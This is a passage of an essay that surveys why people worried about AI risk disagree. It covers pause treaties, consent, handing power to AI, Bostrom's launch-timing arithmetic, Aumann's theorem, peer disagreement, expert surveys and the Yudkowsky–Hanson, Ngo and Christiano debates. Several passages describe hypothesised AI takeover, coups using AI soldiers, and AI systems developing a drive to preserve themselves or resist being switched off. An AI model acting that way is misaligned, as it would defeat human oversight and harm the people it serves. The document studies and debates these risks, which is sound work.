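The terms of the treaty could address part of the fear that a halt would be permanent. The treaty could expire after ten years unless its members voted to renew it. Anyone who opposed a halt only because it might never end should then be willing to accept one, so continued opposition would point to some other reason. Supporters of a halt would have to decide whether they trusted people ten years from now to renew it if alignment remained unsolved, as Grace's argument implies they should.

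## Whether the goal is really shared

Someone who would reject even a halt that expired after ten years may doubt that it would work, or may want something different from the people proposing it. If two people would still choose different strategies after agreeing on every probability, including how likely each strategy is to succeed and what would follow if it did, their values differ. Ann and Ben, in the earlier example, would choose the same strategy once they agreed on the odds. Carla already shares Ann's odds but still chooses to build, so her values differ from Ann's.

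Sometimes a factual dispute lies behind what sounds like a clash of values. In *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, Shapira debates a blogger known as Lumpenspace, who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and is content with that. But Lumpenspace sees no value in filling the universe with tiny paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. He is sure that a superintelligence would find such a goal too boring to pursue. If he became convinced that a very intelligent system could have worthless goals, he would have much the same reason to fear it as Shapira does. He might still welcome a successor with interesting aims, and that part of the disagreement is about values.

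### Consent

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wants governments to stop frontier AI development, as Yudkowsky does. But she thinks his older plans amounted to seizing control of the world. In an interview with Shapira, she says Yudkowsky wanted his team at MIRI to build an AI and use it for a "pivotal act", an action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. She calls this a coup, and complains that he has never asked himself whether it was acceptable. She also thinks that coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, leaves out their consent.

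Shapira replies that the proposal already includes consent, and it does let people's extrapolated selves reject the whole scheme. He also thinks Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced, but Elmore sees plenty of evidence that Yudkowsky would not have.

Shapira's answer concerns the consent people would give, but Elmore wants consent they have actually given. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Suppose Elmore and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would estimate humanity's wishes correctly 99 per cent of the time. That would remove most of the objection if the only reason to ask people were that predictions are unreliable. But Elmore's talk of a coup suggests she thinks people have a right to decide, in which case she would still object.

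This difference has little effect on what Elmore and Yudkowsky want governments to do now. Elmore says a pause should come before any plan and be followed by a period of democratic deliberation. The two could disagree once the pause ended. If enhanced researchers produced a design they were sure was safe and the public voted against building it, Elmore's principle would require the researchers to accept the result.

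Elmore disagrees more sharply with the frontier companies about consent. In an earlier interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she tells Shapira that safety staff at Anthropic talk about reaching the next era safely but not about who will control it. She calls the ambition to bring about that era "a coup of everyone on Earth". Her objection would stand even if Anthropic's AI were proven safe. Amodei's proposed law would address part of it, because elected legislators would set the terms.

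Requiring consent also makes a halt harder to justify. A dying patient who hopes that superintelligence will produce a cure has not agreed to wait. Every strategy imposes something on people who would refuse it, so requiring consent is not enough to decide between halting and building, though it is more useful for deciding who should make that choice.

### Handing power to AI

Under Plan A, governments eventually give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons. Scott Alexander defends going further in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He rejects "successionism", the belief that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests. Supporters of handover, by contrast, put human interests first but think that aligned AI in power might serve them best. Alexander regards the state as a service provider. He argues that people would let robots collect rubbish if robots did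 it better, and he sees no reason to treat legislation differently.

Alexander begins with the army, because whoever commanded AI soldiers could stage the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Even if the American president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve every order, they could rule together as an oligarchy. Letting a majority of voters decide might prevent this, but Alexander doubts that anyone would set up such a system. He would therefore make the soldiers loyal to democracy itself. This is already a kind of handover to AI, because the soldiers' values would be the last protection against tyranny.

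He then imagines an election in which a perfectly aligned AI runs against four well-known politicians. It is more honest and capable than any of them, and its policies are closer to the voter's own. In a further version, every citizen has an AI representative that votes as they would if they had more knowledge and thousands of hours to negotiate, and they can override it.

The blogger Jack Despain Zhou rejects where this leads. Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes Alexander's suggestion that people should tell a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and kindness to "arrange the universe as you see fit". Despain Zhou answers, "I do not consent." He gives several reasons:

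- Perfect alignment is impossible, because even a single mind is a coalition of competing wills. Nobody has one coherent wish that a machine could extrapolate.
- A permanent settlement among those wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.
- Everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they claim.
- The only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves, rather than one in which something else solves all their problems.

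Despain Zhou's claims about alignment and power-seekers describe what minds are like, and Alexander assumes in his example that they are false of the AI. If Despain Zhou accepted that assumption, he could still object that people should run their own lives. So he and Alexander probably differ over values, though perhaps less than their essays suggest. A superintelligence that understood people might see that they wanted to solve many of their own problems, and let them. A future in which people perfect themselves is also close to what transhumanists want.

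Despain Zhou fears that AI is already making people more alike. He keeps noticing the same AI-written style in conference slides, videos and emails. These are one writer's impressions, though, and he acknowledges that some artists use AI to make highly original work. Alexander's evidence is no stronger, because nobody has tested a perfectly aligned AI president.

The dispute over handover also divides people differently from the dispute over strategy. Alexander would hand over power in the right circumstances and supports Plan A's long delay. Someone with Despain Zhou's values could support the same delay and refuse the handover at the end. But waiting to decide is risky if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment. After a decade in which AI did nearly all the work, people might depend on it too heavily to refuse.

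### People alive now and future generations

Carla cared about the people who would die during a halt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only the interests of people alive today count. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when:

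**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting is also an option, and may let researchers make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. A year's wait cuts it to 45 per cent, a gain of 5 percentage points. Bostrom assumes that about 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and those who die during the wait lose a roughly one-in-two chance to benefit. That loss is equivalent to a little over 1 percentage point, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year reduces it by less, and the people who die in that year lose a better chance of a long life. The gain and the loss balance when the risk reaches about 19 per cent, after 9.4 years.

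The assumed death rate overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent a year by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but only about 0.7 per cent of people die each year now. Using 0.7 per cent throughout would lengthen the best wait to about 21 years. That is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. On these assumptions, the best wait is probably between 21 years and the shorter wait calculated with 2.5 per cent.

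Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had considered the interests of everyone who might ever live. By his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of decades therefore loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

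The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom already noted that someone who counts only existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people need advanced technology to arrive while they are still alive.

Counting future generations greatly changes the best date. In the table, the risk again falls by a tenth each year. The first four rows come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and each adds one assumption to the row above. The last row applies the same reasoning to humanity's whole future. It assumes a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year from other dangers, which superintelligence would remove.

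| What counts | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life for people alive now | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 11.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Each extra year is worth less than the one before | 8.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Humanity's whole future | 31 years | 23 years |

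Someone who counts the whole future would wait until the risk had fallen to about 2 per cent. In the 50 per cent case, that person would wait about 170 years if nothing else threatened humanity. The disagreement is greatest when waiting does not improve safety. At a fixed risk of 95 per cent, the calculation based on years of life still favours an immediate launch, while someone who cares mainly about future generations would never launch unless other dangers were just as bad.

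People alive today also have conflicting interests. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not survive a long wait. An AI company's leader has personal interests too. The earlier paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. As a result, better safety techniques could sometimes make extinction more likely. A leader who would never launch at a 98 per cent risk might launch once researchers had reduced it to 19 per cent, while someone who counted future generations would wait until it fell to 2 per cent.

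Better medicine could narrow the gap. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than they now face in ten years. Plan A aims to provide this kind of medicine before superintelligence, so it might satisfy people who would otherwise disagree about how much the future counts.

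In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warns at the start that a full judgement would need important considerations he leaves out, including future generations. But he does conclude that high risks are often worth accepting, and that it would often be best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because he thinks researchers would learn fastest once they could study the real system. People who count only the living usually also care whether their children survive and whether the world goes on, and a total of their own remaining years leaves this out.

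### Gambles that could lose everything

Two people can agree on the odds and on whose interests count, and still disagree about whether to take a gamble. Bostrom's example is a coin toss that doubles a person's remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. Accepting gives the same remaining life on average as refusing, but few people would accept, even if offered $10,000 as well.

Economists describe this caution with a curve on which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. In a common version, the value of living *L* more years is proportional to *L* raised to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. Bostrom uses γ = 0.26, a typical value from research on people's health choices. Someone with that γ would want about a 60 per cent chance of heads before accepting the coin toss. If superintelligence had to be launched now or never, they would accept a risk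 of up to 93 per cent instead of 97 per cent. A much more cautious person, with γ = 0.8, would want an 87 per cent chance of heads and would accept a launch risk of up to 51 per cent.

So if both put the risk at 70 per cent, one would launch and the other would not, even though they agreed about every fact. Ordinary caution matters less when waiting is possible. In the table, caution adds 1.7 years to the wait if the risk starts at 50 per cent.

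Elmore's attitude is harder to fit on a curve. In the earlier interview, she puts the chance of doom at 50 to 60 per cent, but says that her position does not depend on disaster being more likely than not and that she considers the present risk intolerable anyway. She may be very cautious, or she may think that nobody has the right to impose such a gamble on others. Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery, but a heart patient chooses surgery for himself. Someone could accept a risk for themselves and still object to imposing it on other people.

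Some people also judge the act of building dangerous AI separately from its results. Alexander opposes a campaign that urges companies, their employees and whole countries to stop whatever their rivals do. He argues that stopping would leave the world worse off if the race continued without them. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. Suppose both agreed that a careful team's departure would raise the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 42 per cent. By Alexander's reasoning the team should stay, but a strict rule against building would require it to leave.

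But Mowshowitz allows exceptions, and he also disputes the facts. He thinks employees who resign and sound the alarm have an obvious effect. Elmore offers some support for this in her later interview with Shapira, where she says congressional offices were far more receptive about four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But she is not a neutral witness, and other events that summer had also worried politicians. Mowshowitz adds that he and Alexander both support a global pause, and that their practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

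### How much of the dispute is about values

MIRI and Anthropic would probably still disagree even if they weighed the future, consent and risk the same way. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people can't build advanced AI safely, and Bostrom observes that MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The two organisations disagree most about how dangerous it would be to build it soon. The choice between Plan A and Plan S also depends largely on facts, since Lifland would rate the two as close if he thought a treaty was very unlikely to collapse.

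Values have more effect on how long people want to wait when they expect a moderate risk. In the table, everyone who starts from a risk of 50 per cent should want to wait more than six years, far longer than Amodei's measures would provide. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, people who agree on every probability can want anything from an immediate launch to a delay of more than two decades, depending on their values. Values also matter more towards the end of each plan, when someone has to decide whether to give power to AI and who must agree to it first.

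Most of this is argument rather than measurement. Death rates are well measured, and the figure for ordinary caution comes from health research, though nobody in that research was choosing between 40 years of life and 1,400. The risk of launching superintelligence and the speed at which researchers could reduce that risk are assumptions. The account of what Elmore, Amodei or Yudkowsky would do if they agreed on the odds is inferred from their public statements. Studies that sort disagreements into facts and values are a better test of it.

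Alexander asked Amodei about a pause that everyone joined, which partly tests whether the goal is shared. A fuller test would also specify the risk of building AI now and how much each year of waiting would reduce it. Amodei and Yudkowsky could then each name the longest pause they would accept. If their answers were close, most of their dispute would be about how large the risk is and how much waiting would reduce it.

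## Why people with the same goal do not converge

If people who want the same future disagree mainly about facts, they should be able to settle much of the dispute by comparing what they know. A theorem makes this expectation precise, and its conditions suggest why debates about AI rarely end in agreement.

### What ideal reasoners would do

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Two people have a common prior if they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

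Suppose two researchers both start at 50 per cent on whether a new alignment method will work on much stronger systems. Each privately runs a separate test that is right 80 per cent of the time. One gets a good result and moves to 80 per cent, while the other gets a bad result and moves to 20 per cent. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out the other's result without seeing the data. The two results cancel out, so both researchers return to 50 per cent.

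*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who glimpse a car speeding away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John estimates the car's age at X years and Mary estimates it at Y. This could be true in many situations. For example, John might have had a clear view, or he might know a lot about cars. His estimate is X in all of these situations, so if he knew only that he was in one of them, he would still say X. By the same reasoning, Mary would still say Y. They would then have identical information and a common prior, so they would have to give the same answer, which means X must equal Y.

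The result depends heavily on the common prior. Suppose the two researchers start at 90 and 10 per cent instead, and both see the same two good results. Each result multiplies their odds by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The optimist's odds rise from 9:1 to 144:1, or about 99 per cent, and the pessimist's rise from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, but they are still 35 points apart. Two more good results would bring them to almost 100 and 97 per cent, while one good result and one bad one would cancel out.

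### Whether persistent disagreement is dishonest

Real people keep disagreeing for years after learning each other's opinions. Cowen and Hanson argue that the theorem's unrealistic assumptions do not explain this, because similar results hold under weaker ones. If John and Mary each see only a small chance that the other is lying or has misheard, their estimates can still differ only slightly. Similar limits on disagreement apply even if they have many biases, as long as each has a rational core that corrects for them, as a sensible chief executive corrects for unreliable staff reports.

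Neither of two such people could predict whether the other's next estimate would be higher or lower than their own. But Yudkowsky can safely predict that Amodei's next estimate of the danger from AI will be lower than his own.

Cowen and Hanson tentatively blame each person's prior belief that they reason better than others. Genes could encode that single belief, though they cannot encode an opinion on every topic. Chance differences in mood and framing would then be enough to produce endless disputes. In one survey they cite, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

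People readily criticise this kind of self-flattery in others. Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a standard of rationality that they hold everyone else to. They think most people believe what they say but deceive themselves about why they believe it.

Knowing the theorem does not seem to help much. Cowen and Hanson thank Bostrom and Yudkowsky for comments on their paper, but Hanson and Yudkowsky failed to agree about AI when they debated it in 2008.

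The simplest defence of this disagreement is that reasonable people can start from different priors. Some theorists think no differences in priors are rational, and others would allow any. Cowen and Hanson report an argument that people should not keep a prior that they got by chance. A researcher who learned about AI from Yudkowsky's essays might have started with a very different view if she had first worked at an AI company. That is a good reason for her to be less confident, but it does not establish which prior she should have started with.

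Even people with a common prior may disagree. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that both people commonly know what their shared prior is and that each revises it correctly. He constructs examples in which one of these assumptions fails and the two people disagree, although each knows exactly what the other thinks.

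The two researchers show why it matters to know the other person's prior. Someone who reports 20 per cent after a single test got a bad result if they started at 50 per cent, but a good one if they started at about 6 per cent. A listener who doesn't know the starting figure can't tell whether to become more or less hopeful.

Much evidence is also hard to put into words. An engineer who has trained models for years may sense when one is about to misbehave without being able to explain how she knows. Bogardus (2009) draws a similar distinction between knowledge from reports and knowledge from direct acquaintance. In Aumann's setting, the engineer would not have to explain her hunch, because her stated probability would already reflect it. In practice, her listeners cannot easily tell a trained instinct from a bias, and the people who disagree with her have instincts too.

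Reaching agreement may also take too long. A commenter on the essay *Disagreement comes from the dark world* objects that ideal reasoners may have no efficient way to reach the agreement Aumann described. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Lederman quotes, concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. But his result is about idealised reasoners, and a choice of AI strategy depends on dozens of linked estimates that few people have written down.

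These replies show that people can disagree about AI for years without being dishonest. They are less reassuring about any particular person, because someone who trusts their own judgement too much could give the same replies.

### Whether to move towards an equal

Philosophers have asked what a person should do when an "epistemic peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question, disagrees. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which gives the peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. Elga considers it absurd that people who favoured their own conclusions could decide, just from a long series of disagreements with a peer, that the peer had made most of the mistakes. According to Kelly (2010), David Christensen is sympathetic to a similar policy of "splitting the difference".

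In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view. He argues that what people should believe depends on all their evidence, including what they had before they learned of the disagreement. If two peers study the same facts and only one reasons correctly, the facts still support that person's conclusion, so that person should give it extra weight. This is hard to apply in practice because the person who made the mistake also feels sure of having reasoned correctly.

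If Ann and Ben, from the earlier example, regarded each other as peers and averaged all their estimates, halting would score 0.48 and careful building 0.55. Ann would switch to building, and Ben would still choose it. If Ann gave Ben's estimates only a third of the weight, she would still narrowly prefer halting. Her choice therefore depends on how much she trusts his judgement as well as on what she thinks about AI.

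It is hard to say who counts as a peer in this debate. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers only if they are equal in general qualities such as intelligence and honesty, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. Researchers at frontier companies study models that outsiders have never seen, while some of their critics have spent much longer studying the theory of how alignment could fail. A good record of predictions might show whose judgement to trust, but neither side has often made predictions precise enough to score.

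People's views about AI also affect whom they consider a peer. Under Elga's rule, quoted by the philosopher Benjamin Sherman, people should judge how likely they are to be right as they would have before thinking the question through. But people who worry about AI have usually thought about it for years. Someone who believes alignment is extremely hard may see another researcher's confidence as a sign of poor judgement, and the confident researcher may see pessimism the same way. Both can then accept the equal weight view and still keep their original view.

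Someone who believes in splitting the difference also faces a problem when a peer rejects that view, because they would have to move partway towards rejecting it too. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts this objection and recommends compromising on many other questions but not on how to respond to disagreement.

### What keeps the estimates apart

**Few outcomes.** Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people must rely on weaker evidence than the tests in the example. Suppose an event is 60 per cent likely if alignment is fairly easy and 50 per cent likely if it is hard. Seeing the event multiplies the odds that alignment is fairly easy by only 1.2. Someone who started at 10 per cent would need about 25 such events in a row to reach 90 per cent, whereas four good results from the researchers' tests would be enough. The attack on Hugging Face was more dramatic,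 but supporters of both models of alignment could explain most of it.

When direct evidence is scarce, people rely on similar cases, and they often disagree about which cases are similar. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) contrasts two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that countermeasures come too late if the first failure is fatal.

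People who share the same fears also rely on different historical precedents. For example, the restraint on human cloning suggests that an AI treaty would last, while the nuclear deal with Iran suggests that it would be fragile. Both precedents are real, and no other events show which is the better guide.

**Shared sources.** People may agree because they all got their opinion from the same source. Suppose a listener is 50 per cent confident in a claim and three colleagues each report 80. The listener should move to about 98 per cent if the colleagues ran three separate tests, but only to 80 if they all read about the same test. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander have all given figures or arguments in favour of Plan A, but all three have worked with the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had studied treaties separately.

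**Selection into camps.** People choose colleagues and employers partly because of what they already believe. The Oxford researcher who was more worried about AI than his colleagues in 2012 suspected that this was because he had joined the institute over AI and they had joined over other risks. He concluded that AI was probably less dangerous than he felt it to be. Few people make that correction. People also leave organisations when they change their minds, as Coxon left Anthropic, and those who stay then hear less disagreement.

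Staff at a frontier AI company have a career incentive to believe that careful building can work, while campaigners whose donors fear AI have a financial incentive to believe that it cannot. Such beliefs can benefit the people who hold them, whether or not they are true. Cowen and Hanson note that scientists who are unreasonably optimistic about their projects may work harder, and that a salesman is more persuasive if he thinks he likes the product for its merits. When they asked academics about trying to disagree less, many said it would feel dishonest or destroy their identity.

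It is easy to allege that financial incentives shape people's views on AI risk, but hard to rule out that people chose jobs that fit the views they already held. An engineer who thinks the risk is manageable is more likely to take a job at Anthropic, so her opinion may have led her to the job rather than resulted from it. A financial motive is also a reason to check someone's argument, not evidence that the argument is wrong.

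### Wei Dai's explanation of himself

The programmer Wei Dai (2012), in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, applied this kind of suspicion to his own views. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe and good for people. Many critics rejected the Singularity Institute's plan to build it, but Dai noticed that they could not agree on what the Institute should do instead. He listed seven rival proposals:

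- improve computer security
- improve laws and institutions
- upload minds to computers
- amplify human intelligence
- build AI that does not act on its own
- join mainstream AI research, or trust the people doing it
- stop worrying and work on more ordinary goals

Dai himself had suggested uploading or intelligence amplification. His cynical explanation was that he tends to be too optimistic about a technology at first and to lose hope as he learns the details, so he prefers the technologies he knows least about. He had lost his early enthusiasm for the cypherpunk movement, which hoped to protect freedom through cryptography, in the same way, after inventing some of the necessary technology himself. He declined to explain the other critics' views, to avoid offending them, but he did not trust the Institute's judgement much more than theirs.

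The same pattern might help explain why the Institute, after years of work on alignment theory, lost hope in that approach and now favours intelligence amplification, one of the proposals on Dai's list. But the pattern doesn't fit everyone. Amodei knows how companies train AI as well as almost anyone, and he is optimistic about making it safe.

One commenter argued that Dai was too pessimistic about the critics. Suppose there are 10,000 possible research topics, and three critics each draw up a shortlist of ten that always includes the best one. Together they endorse at most 28 topics, so all three would almost certainly reject any given bad topic. But if each then picks a favourite at random from their own shortlist, the chance that all three pick the best topic is one in a thousand. Experts can therefore be very good at ruling out bad strategies and still disagree about which is best.

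Dai replied that people disagree even about whether a given approach helps or does harm, so funding the most popular few might not be safe. Casper's view that some alignment research increases the danger is a recent example. Dai also rejected averaging everyone's answers, because he thought people shared many biases that averaging would not remove.

### Evidence from experts and podcasts

Two studies of the sources of disagreement also include people who doubt that AI poses a serious risk, so they are only indirect evidence about why people who are already worried disagree.

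*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Two-thirds were academics, about 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are exaggerated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Experts in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

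Many of the experts Field surveyed did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the term for MIRI's point that AI systems with almost any goal would try to survive. The figure was 58 per cent for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, and 77 per cent for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

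Experts who knew terms such as "scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" were more worried about AI risk. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people may also learn the terms because they are worried. The link was also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether experts thought the risks were overstated.

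Field also had each expert read one of four short texts, three warnings and one ordinary technology article. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people continued past the reading, and the data were too weak to show whether it had any effect. A short text is a poor substitute for months of study, but if unfamiliarity were the whole problem, the reading might have changed opinions more clearly.

Unfamiliar terms cannot explain why Yudkowsky disagrees with Christiano, or MIRI with Anthropic, since all of them know the vocabulary well. The survey is also weak evidence about how safety researchers disagree among themselves, because only about ten took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and interest in AI safety may have affected who did.

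Koçak and colleagues studied public arguments instead of asking people questions. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that did not simply follow from another disagreement.

| What the two sides disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all the claims in their arguments |
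| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder of the disagreement. The guests talked a lot about present facts but disagreed about them relatively little. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of AI and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. This supports the view that most of the dispute is about what AI will do rather than what people want. Forecasters who debated in a structured study reached a similar conclusion.

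The figure for values is less certain than the others, because guests often leave their values unstated. The language models inferred about 43 per cent of the value claims from the rest of what each guest said. Arguments that sound good in conversation also do better on a podcast, and guests may have other reasons that they keep to themselves.

The study also leaves out the disputes that matter most for choosing a strategy, because Koçak and colleagues compared optimists only with pessimists. They would never have paired two guests who both expected disaster but disagreed about whether to seek a treaty or build AI carefully.

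## What happened when the two sides argued in a structured way

Unlike most podcast guests, some people in the AI debate have used methods designed to find the claim that divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, has also twice recruited people who disagreed about AI and measured how much weeks of argument changed their views.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a method called double crux. A crux is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a crux for two people at once, one of whom believes it while the other doesn't. The method goes as follows:

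1. Two people pick a disagreement and make sure that it isn't only about words.
2. They make it specific, ideally by turning it into a choice between actions.
3. Each looks for the claims that hold up their own view, and asks of each claim, "If this turned out to be false, would I change my mind?"
4. They compare their lists and look for a claim that matters to both.
5. They imagine learning the answer, check that they really would change their minds, and then investigate that claim instead of the original question. If it is still too broad, they start again from there.

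Here each person looks for the weak points in their own view, rather than in the other side's as they would in an ordinary debate.

Suppose Ann, who wants a halt, and Ben, who wants careful building, each look for cruxes. Ann quickly finds two, because she would switch to building if she adopted Ben's view of either alignment or treaties. Ben has more trouble, because he would change his mind only if he accepted Ann's view of both.

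Their double crux is therefore both that alignment is hard and that a treaty has a reasonable chance of holding, which means better than one in four if alignment is as hard as Ann thinks. If they investigated alignment and found it easy, Ann would come to agree with Ben. If they found it hard, Ben would not switch until they had looked into treaties as well, so Ann could win a debate about alignment alone without changing what Ben wants to do.

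Double crux works best when a view rests on a few claims. Someone who favours building for ten small reasons may find that no single one is a crux. There is also little controlled evidence that people who use the method agree more often than people who simply talk.

### Stating the other side's view

Before looking for a crux, people need to know what the other side thinks. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test this, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. People answer questions as if they held the opposing view, and judges who hold that view try to pick out the impostors. In a simpler version, one person restates the other's view until the other agrees that the summary is accurate.

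Many familiar summaries in the AI debate would fail the test. Someone who says that MIRI's case depends on a sudden leap in ability would fail, because MIRI expects disaster even if AI improves slowly. So would someone who says that Anthropic expects today's methods to align a superintelligence. People who pass the test understand each other, but they may still disagree.

### The 2008 debate

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog in 2008, they mainly disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because he believed intelligence depends mostly on a few deep insights about how to design a mind. Hanson thought it depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and many small improvements. He expected developers to copy and trade these, so nobody would get far ahead.

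After weeks of argument with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote *What I Think, If Not Why*, which lists his positions without defending them. He thought they could discuss his reasons only once they were clear about what he believed. He was especially frustrated that Hanson seemed to think Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build their own values into an AI. His plan was for the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's own preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war.

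They did make some progress on takeoff speed. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow far faster than it ever had, and Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that organisations can keep secrets for two years. This narrowed the question to whether an AI project could stay secret long enough, but they did not settle it.

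The two debated again before an audience in 2011. By Hanson's account, the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson after it. Both lost votes, so the debate seems to have done more to make people less sure than to convert them.

Later events have partly supported both of them. In his list, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of building intelligence by storing vast numbers of facts as sentences, and programs that learn for themselves have since overtaken such systems. But he also expected a well-designed mind to need little data at first, whereas language models learn from an enormous body of human writing. Several companies have also stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would have expected.

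### The conversations of 2021 and 2023

In 2021 Yudkowsky held long written conversations with Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano. All three feared a catastrophe from AI, so these exchanges resemble the dispute between Ann and Ben more than the 2008 debate does.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could do work that would save the world, such as solving alignment, before it became too dangerous to use. Ngo suggested building systems that propose plans but do not carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would remove only a little of the danger, because a search powerful enough to find a world-changing plan could find one that harmed people in ways they would not notice. Ngo accepted that a very capable system pursuing large goals would be dangerous, but he was not convinced that useful systems would have to be like that. He also asked what Yudkowsky's theory of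 intelligence had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky compared the theory to the laws of physics that rule out perpetual motion machines, but Ngo doubted it deserved nearly as much confidence as those laws.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it became powerful enough to take over, because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology first. Yudkowsky expected the most important change to be abrupt, as it was when humans became much more intelligent than other apes. Christiano conceded that there was a real chance of a sudden takeoff, and Yudkowsky conceded that progress might look smooth until shortly before the end. These concessions made the dispute harder to settle because both could expect similar things in the next few years. They spent a long time looking for something to bet on and found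 little beyond AI's performance in mathematics competitions.

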